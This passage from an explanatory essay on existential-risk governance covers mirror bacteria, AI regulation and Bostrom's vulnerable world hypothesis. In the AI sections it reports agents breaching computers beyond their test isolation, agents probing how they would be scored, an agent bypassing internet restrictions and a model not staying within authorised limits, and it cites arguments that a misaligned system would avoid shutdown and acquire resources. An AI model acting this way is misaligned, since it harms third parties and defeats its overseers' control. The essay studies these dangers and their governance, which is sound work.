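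The warning about mirror bacteria changed much more. Scientists have since scaled back or abandoned projects to create them, and those who issued the warning believe that nobody is now actively trying. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris held the first international conference on the subject, and the National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting in September 2026. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for "red lines" and suggests a dedicated global forum to define them.

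None of these steps is binding, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, binds researchers who take federal money. It classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and bars federal funding for it at home and abroad. Researchers who find that a federally funded project has entered this category must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

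The policy has a large gap because it does not require institutions to stop privately funded work of this kind. An institution that takes federal money must report such work but is only encouraged to stop it. An institution that takes none is only encouraged to set up similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all research of this kind in the United States would require new legislation. Agencies have until January 2027 to write the detailed guidance.

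The gap is even larger internationally. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by co-hosts of the Singapore meeting, notes that there is no binding global ban. The ideas RAND has collected include outlawing mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. This would quickly give the ban a legal basis, but the convention has no inspectors.

RAND has also published the fullest argument for acting early. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that reactive governance would fail because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They think adaptive governance, which tightens the rules as evidence arrives, would also offer little protection because there are few reliable early warning signs. Since a mirror organism made anywhere could threaten everyone,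 they want the United States to work with China in particular. They warn that an agreement among American allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

### Where to draw the line

Almost nobody defends creating mirror bacteria, but many scientists want to keep making mirror molecules, which are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. According to the Straits Times article, more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A ban on both mirror bacteria and mirror molecules would therefore do harm, and the experts at the British meeting thought that stopping all such research would leave the country less able to manage the risks.

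The hardest cases are technologies that could be both useful and dangerous. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, could simplify the production of medicines, but it could also bring mirror life closer. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should build one. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The Straits Times article instead recommends increasing scrutiny in stages as research comes closer to a self-replicating organism. Staged scrutiny lets more of the useful research continue, but it depends on somebody noticing when a project reaches the next stage, and Kalra and colleagues doubt that the signs will be clear.

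Some researchers also object that it is imprudent to raise alarms and call for moratoriums before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports. The timing is uncertain. Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years, while the British experts thought that mirror organisms were at least decades away but could not rule out a breakthrough. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell was neither mirrored nor truly alive, but researchers would have to make an ordinary synthetic cell before a mirrored one.

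An early ban on creating mirror bacteria would make sense even if the warning about them were probably wrong, because it would cost so little. Suppose that mirror bacteria would bring $10 billion of benefits that nobody could get another way, and would do $10 trillion of harm if the warning is right. A ban is then worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right exceeds 10 billion ÷ 10 trillion, or 0.1%. A broader ban would require stronger evidence. If it also stopped $1 trillion of useful research, the chance would have to exceed about 10%.

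### Why researchers disagree about AI

Restricting AI would forgo far larger benefits than restricting mirror bacteria, so the strength of the evidence matters more. Researchers who consider AI an existential risk point out that several companies aim to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to make sure such a system pursues the goals its makers intended. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire money, computers and influence, since these help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, people might be unable to stop it. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

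People could also use AI to create other dangers. The Straits Times article cites a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, arguing that a sufficiently powerful model could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. An agency that watched only laboratories, or only AI companies, could miss this connection.

Sceptics dispute several steps in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. They think societies should strengthen their defences against many kinds of misuse and accident. They also think drastic measures to prevent a hypothetical superintelligence could make things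 worse by concentrating control of AI among a few people or organisations.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, takes a position between the two. It includes existential risks among five kinds of danger from AI, but finds that researchers do not yet understand well what could trigger them. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance, and remain able to withdraw a system or shut it down.

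### What governments and companies have agreed

By late 2026 several such measures existed, and they differ in when they act, whom they bind and how far they reach.

| Measure | When it acts | Force | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Before harm, with reports after incidents | Binding | 27 states, and foreign companies that sell there |
| Californian and New York laws | Before harm, with reports after incidents | Binding, mainly on disclosure | Two US states, New York from January 2027 |
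| Developers' own thresholds | Before harm | Voluntary | One company each |
| White House accord | Before harm | Voluntary | Six American companies |
| US–China incident channel | After an incident | Political agreement | Two states |
| US–China dialogue | Before harm | Talks only | Two states |
| UN panel and dialogue | Before harm | No power to make rules | All UN members |

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act applies to models that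 companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far it covers models inside a laboratory before release.

California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could obey it fully and still release a model that most people would consider too risky. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

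Developers' own thresholds go further on paper, since they describe capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers. It began releasing a more limited version two days later. So the threshold limited access to the most dangerous functions but did not stop the release.

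A company can also rewrite its thresholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Race models predict this competitive pressure, which one company's promise cannot remove.

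Some people in the industry have therefore called for joint action on the speed of development. A July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was a non-binding proposal. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

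On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditor could notice that a company was ignoring its own thresholds, but nobody can take a company to court for breaking the accord.

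Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it would not prevent the accident. Neither government agreed to limit what its companies may build.

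The UN has the widest membership but the least power. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes a General Assembly resolution that sets up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses evidence but does not write rules. It could still be useful, because states that accept the same assessment may find it easier to agree on limits later.

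The international arrangements in the table are not binding, and the binding rules come from the EU and two American states. Preparation within countries is also uneven. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report assessed 24 countries using information available through August. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report covers only civilian uses, not military ones.

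### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of agents had taken part and concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them.

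At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These accidents support one step in the argument for existential risk, that a system may break through limits its makers intended when doing so helps it reach a goal. They are much weaker evidence for the later steps, because the agents were doing well-defined tasks and people stopped them. Both companies were running the kind of test meant to reveal dangers in advance. Such tests can cause harm if the isolation fails, so early governance needs rules for testing as well as for release.

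OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused other risky work for several weeks. These measures were reactions, and OpenAI's did not prevent a second failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access. The company then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports.

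OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, looks more like foresight. The release was planned for October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted before the model had done any harm, though the summer's accidents had probably made the company more careful. The EU's rules also predate the accidents by two years. The White House accord and the US–China channel came afterwards, but that alone does not prove that the accidents caused them.

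All of these steps came before the disaster that worries Hinton and Bengio, but small accidents may not show how a much more capable system would fail. The companies also chose the pauses themselves and could end them on their own.

### The case against early rules

Governments that oppose binding rules for AI have serious arguments. A rule written too soon may regulate the wrong thing. The EU's threshold, for example, is based on the computing power used in training, but a developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The EU has also found it hard to act early. In July 2026 it postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027 or later, partly because technical standards were not ready. It kept its rules for the most powerful models, which shows that a government can relax one part of an early law and keep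 the rest.

Wildavsky's objection that costly rules drive out small organisations applies to AI too, and delay could deprive people of longer lives as well as growth, as in Jones's models. These arguments are strongest against licences and long moratoriums, and much weaker against incident reports, secure testing and thresholds that impose no cost until a model reaches them.

The United States government objects to international control in particular. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump promised in September 2026 never to "stifle" the technology. His administration fears that restrictions would let China take the lead. China supports a framework centred on the UN and has proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The 2025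 World Internet Conference report, which favours the same approach, accuses some states of using technology controls to gain a strategic advantage. Each side can therefore see the other's safety proposals as a way to get ahead in AI.

The same American administration that resists binding rules for AI has banned federal funding for mirror organisms, although the evidence for that hazard is more theoretical and nobody has yet had an accident with one. The difference is that restricting AI could mean giving up wealth and military power, while mirror bacteria appear to offer neither. Kalra and colleagues warn that this could change if a state came to believe it could control mirror life as a weapon. They therefore want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying to.

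## Could strong global prevention itself be dangerous?

If making mirror bacteria one day became easy enough for one person to do, a promise between governments never to make them would not stop a determined biologist. To stop every such person, governments would have to watch people far more closely than they do now, and every country would have to take part. Institutions with that much power might themselves cause an existential catastrophe.

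### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks luck has kept people from drawing one, and they can't put a ball back once it is out.

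His main example is an imaginary history in which people can make nuclear weapons from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In that history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would have found the secret anyway. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would have destroyed cities.

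The general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they had to sacrifice a great deal.

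"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but mostly discusses this weaker one.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

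| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops attackers in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global warming several times stronger than the real kind | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
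| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A collider that produces a dangerous strangelet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Milder remedies would not cover all of these. Ending technological progress would be unrealistic and, in Bostrom's view, itself an existential catastrophe. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help little. Suppose 10,000 people would use a Type 1 technology, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If governments halved the number of willing attackers, the remaining 5,000 would still be enough in 92.5% of cases. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the number would cut the risk by 5–10%.

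He therefore concludes that being generally able to survive black balls would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. As an example of what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 a person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for today's population. Because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days, governments would in some cases need it in place before anyone made the discovery.

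### What the hypothesis leaves open

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He says that protection against black balls is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the urn contains one. He says he has not weighed this reason against the opposing arguments, and he does not conclude that governments should build the Panopticon.

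A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, points out that critics often miss these conditions. But Bostrom's summary for policymakers encourages a less careful reading, because it states that a general capacity to deal with Type 1 inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance, while his doubts appear only in the main text.

The comparison with an urn also makes people seem more helpless than they are. Researchers identified the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had made them, so people can sometimes recognise a dangerous technology before they invent it. Bostrom accepts this and recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. His case for watching everyone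 depends on inventions that such measures would miss.

Even then, the surveillance might not work well. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless person in 1,000, it would flag about eight million harmless people, roughly 1,000 for every person in the residual. Surveillance would also do little about Type 2a dangers. Bostrom thinks it could make them worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on strong governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their citizens.

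### A tyranny that nobody could end

Bostrom raised the most serious objection in 2013. He wrote that, without adequate safeguards, global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone continually or censor dangerous information indefinitely would itself create very significant existential risks. A repressive regime could bring permanent stagnation or flawed realisation, two of his classes of existential catastrophe. Constant surveillance, he added, combined with drugs or other forms of brain control, might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

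The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely. He summarised his argument on the economics website Econlib (2005) and developed it in a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008). A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, who travelled in Western Europe before he led the Soviet Union, fits this pattern. Rivals can also remove a regime by force, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945.

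The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* defines world government as the union of all humankind under one political authority, and notes that it has arguably never existed. Such a government would have no rivals, so Caplan considers any movement towards it the great political danger, and anything that helps regimes with succession the great technological one. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad. By contrast, more than 2.5 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall.

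This evidence comes from a handful of regimes, and rivals do not always bring a regime down. North Korea's rulers have passed power from father to son twice, despite a rich and free neighbour. Losing its rivals would also not by itself make a tyranny permanent. Suppose that each year a regime has a 1.5% chance of falling because of its rivals and a 0.5% chance of falling for internal reasons. It would last about 50 years on average with rivals and 200 without them. To last indefinitely, it would also have to eliminate the internal causes, which would probably take the kind of technology Caplan and Bostrom fear.

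A world government would not necessarily become totalitarian. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, agrees with Caplan about the danger but guesses that if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%. But even a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe would be very high.

Caplan's argument does not count against ordinary treaties. States that agree to destroy their chemical weapons remain independent, and can still criticise one another and take in refugees. The argument has much more force against worldwide surveillance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom thinks no state could be allowed to refuse to monitor its citizens, even if its constitution protected their privacy. But the countries most likely to refuse for that reason are the free ones that Caplan relies on to outlast a tyranny.

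### Response risk and emergency powers

Prevention can do harm long before anyone sets up a world government. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this response risk, the danger that a response to a threat will itself cause damage. They think research on existential risk is especially prone to it because of what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the total view of population ethics, strong longtermism and transhumanism.

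Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all these views. In a survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet these views affect which outcomes count as catastrophes, since Bostrom's definition includes permanent stagnation as well as extinction. Cremer and Kemp describe the result as a trap in which people must either develop dangerous technologies and accept surveillance to control them, or stop developing them and suffer the "catastrophe" of stagnation.

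Some people think governments could more often stop developing dangerous technologies. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, and in 1976 a treaty banned hostile uses of weather modification. Research seems to have declined afterwards. But weather control had doubtful military value, so this case is weak evidence that states would give up technologies they badly want.

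Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the definition is good, but it leaves the vulnerable world hypothesis mostly intact. A technology that let anyone kill a billion people would alarm even people who don't care about transhumanism. They also go too far in calling the Panopticon Bostrom's "preferred solution", since he gives no overall verdict on it.

Their historical examples are a stronger argument. Governments often use a threat to claim emergency powers and then keep them, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". They point to the fall of the Roman Republic and Germany's Weimar Republic. In February 1933, the day after a fire at the German parliament, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties, and the Nazis kept it in force until 1945. In the United States, Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It allowed the government to detain some migrants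 indefinitely without prosecuting them, and helped support the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because they already pose an existential risk. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear launch. That fear also led to far greater military secrecy, which Cremer and Kemp think did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

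Emergency powers do not always last. Many governments took them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most democracies later gave them up. But their benefits are unclear. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. Countries that rely on such powers may differ in other ways, so the study does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it does make it harder to assume that they save lives.

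The evidence that mass surveillance works is also weak. In 2014 a US government oversight board examined the bulk collection of telephone records and found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Cameras on everyone would reveal far more than telephone records, so the Panopticon might work better, but nobody has tested anything like it.

### Threats that nobody can measure

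Voters can eventually see whether a flood barrier works, but they could not tell whether a programme had cut the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%. Humanity's chance of surviving 50 years would be 90% without the programme and 95% with it, so it would very probably survive either way. A leader could therefore claim success for almost any measure, and no failure would force the government to end it.

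Bostrom listed the political exploitation of existential risks among the obstacles to reducing them. He feared that the risks could be used to justify costly and oppressive security agencies, and restrictions on the liberties that keep societies "free and sane", which could increase existential risk overall. He suggested that people who become more worried about existential risks might become correspondingly less worried about smaller ones, such as terrorism. New fears would then not simply add to the powers governments already have, though security agencies rarely give up powers voluntarily. Companies that profit from a dangerous technology can also exploit uncertainty, by dismissing any warning as speculation.

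When nobody can measure a danger, much depends on who judges it. Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are in such a plan. People need some idea of a good future before they can decide what threatens it, and the necessary sacrifices will not suit everyone. Researchers on existential risk work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and depend heavily on a few very rich donors. Their conclusions may still be right, but they have no authority to accept a risk of tyranny on everyone else's behalf.

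### When is one existential risk worth another?

Suppose a programme lowers the risk of extinction by *a* percentage points but raises the risk of lasting tyranny by *b*. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and a future under tyranny *k*. Ignoring other costs and the small chance that both dangers would come true, the programme is worthwhile if

a > b(1 − k)

The answer depends on how bad the tyranny would be. The table shows the largest increase in the risk of tyranny that would be worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points.

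| A future under lasting tyranny | Value of k | Largest acceptable increase |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as a good future | 0.5 | 4 points |
| No better than extinction | 0 | 2 points |
| As bad as a good future is good | −1 | 1 point |

Maxipok leads to the same answer as the middle row, because it treats every existential catastrophe alike. Someone who thinks life under the regime would be worse than no life should accept much less.

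A programme can pass this test and still be a mistake if a safer one would prevent nearly as many catastrophes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an invention that would let one person cause extinction, and a tyranny would be no better than extinction. Universal surveillance would stop 80% of such catastrophes but add three percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Controls on DNA synthesis and a few types of laboratory would stop 60% and add 0.1 percentage points.

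| Programme | Cut in extinction risk | Added risk of tyranny | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal surveillance | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Targeted controls | 6 points | 0.1 points | 5.9 points |

Surveillance is better than nothing here, but worse than the targeted controls. Adding it to them would not help either. It could reduce extinction risk by at most four more points. If it raised the share of catastrophes stopped from 60% to 80%, it would reduce extinction risk by only about two points and raise tyranny risk by nearly three.

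Nobody knows the real figures. Bostrom thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and that a careful system built in calm times could even reduce that risk by replacing a worse one built in a panic. In that case *b* would be negative. History gives more reason to expect *b* to be positive, since governments have often kept and extended powers they introduced for a narrower purpose.

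### Safeguards

Better design could make *b* smaller. Each of these safeguards addresses a particular danger.

| Danger | Safeguard | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use their powers for other purposes | Limited mandate | Governments widen the mandate |
| The authorities watch everyone | Checks on materials and facilities | The dangerous ingredients are everywhere |
| Emergency powers become permanent | Expiry clause | Legislators renew the powers routinely |
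| A small group decides for humanity | Citizens' assembly | Governments ignore it |
| One faction takes over the system | Divided powers | One holder of power controls the others |

Bostrom's argument supports only a limited mandate. It calls for the ability to suppress acts that almost everybody strongly opposes and to settle interstate disputes that could devastate civilisation. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can keep control of a mandate as it grows. When members extended it in 2016 to gases that warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, the change bound only the states that ratified it. National security laws have been harder to contain. The Patriot Act authorised secret search warrants across the United States, but by 2013 fewer than 1% of requests for them concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

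Verification does not always require watching people. The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 by measuring vibrations and other physical signs, and nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. These methods work because large explosions are hard to hide and nuclear weapons need rare materials. Controls on DNA synthesis apply the same idea to biology, but they would fail if anyone could make the necessary DNA at home.

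Expiry clauses matter because the risk of misuse accumulates. If a surveillance system has a 0.1% chance each year of being taken over by a tyrant, the risk is about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. Roman dictators originally had to give up power within six months, a rule that worked for some three centuries before Sulla and then Julius Caesar took the office without a limit. In the United States, Congress gave 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But another expiry date forced a debate in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records. An expiry clause may therefore do little unless a government has to show new evidence before it can renew its powers.

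Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine policies on existential risk before governments adopt them. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals, and that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. These findings are encouraging, but famines are familiar and visible, and democracies have built large nuclear arsenals. Assemblies on climate change provide more direct evidence. Their members have often recommended stronger action than their governments were taking, which suggests that ordinary people can take a long-term danger seriously after studying it. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed climate change, but no government had to act on their advice. An assembly also cannot include people not yet born, and it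 would be too slow for decisions needed within hours.

Bostrom suggests dividing control of surveillance so that the system works only if several independent parties agree, and showing each official only the information they need. If three parties each had a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that all three would become corrupt would be 0.1%. But requiring agreement could slow the response to a real emergency. If each party had a 95% chance of responding in time, there would be a 14% chance that at least one would not.

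The 0.1% figure also depends on the three parties being truly independent. The Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let parliament cancel them. When parliament cancelled one in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decree again.
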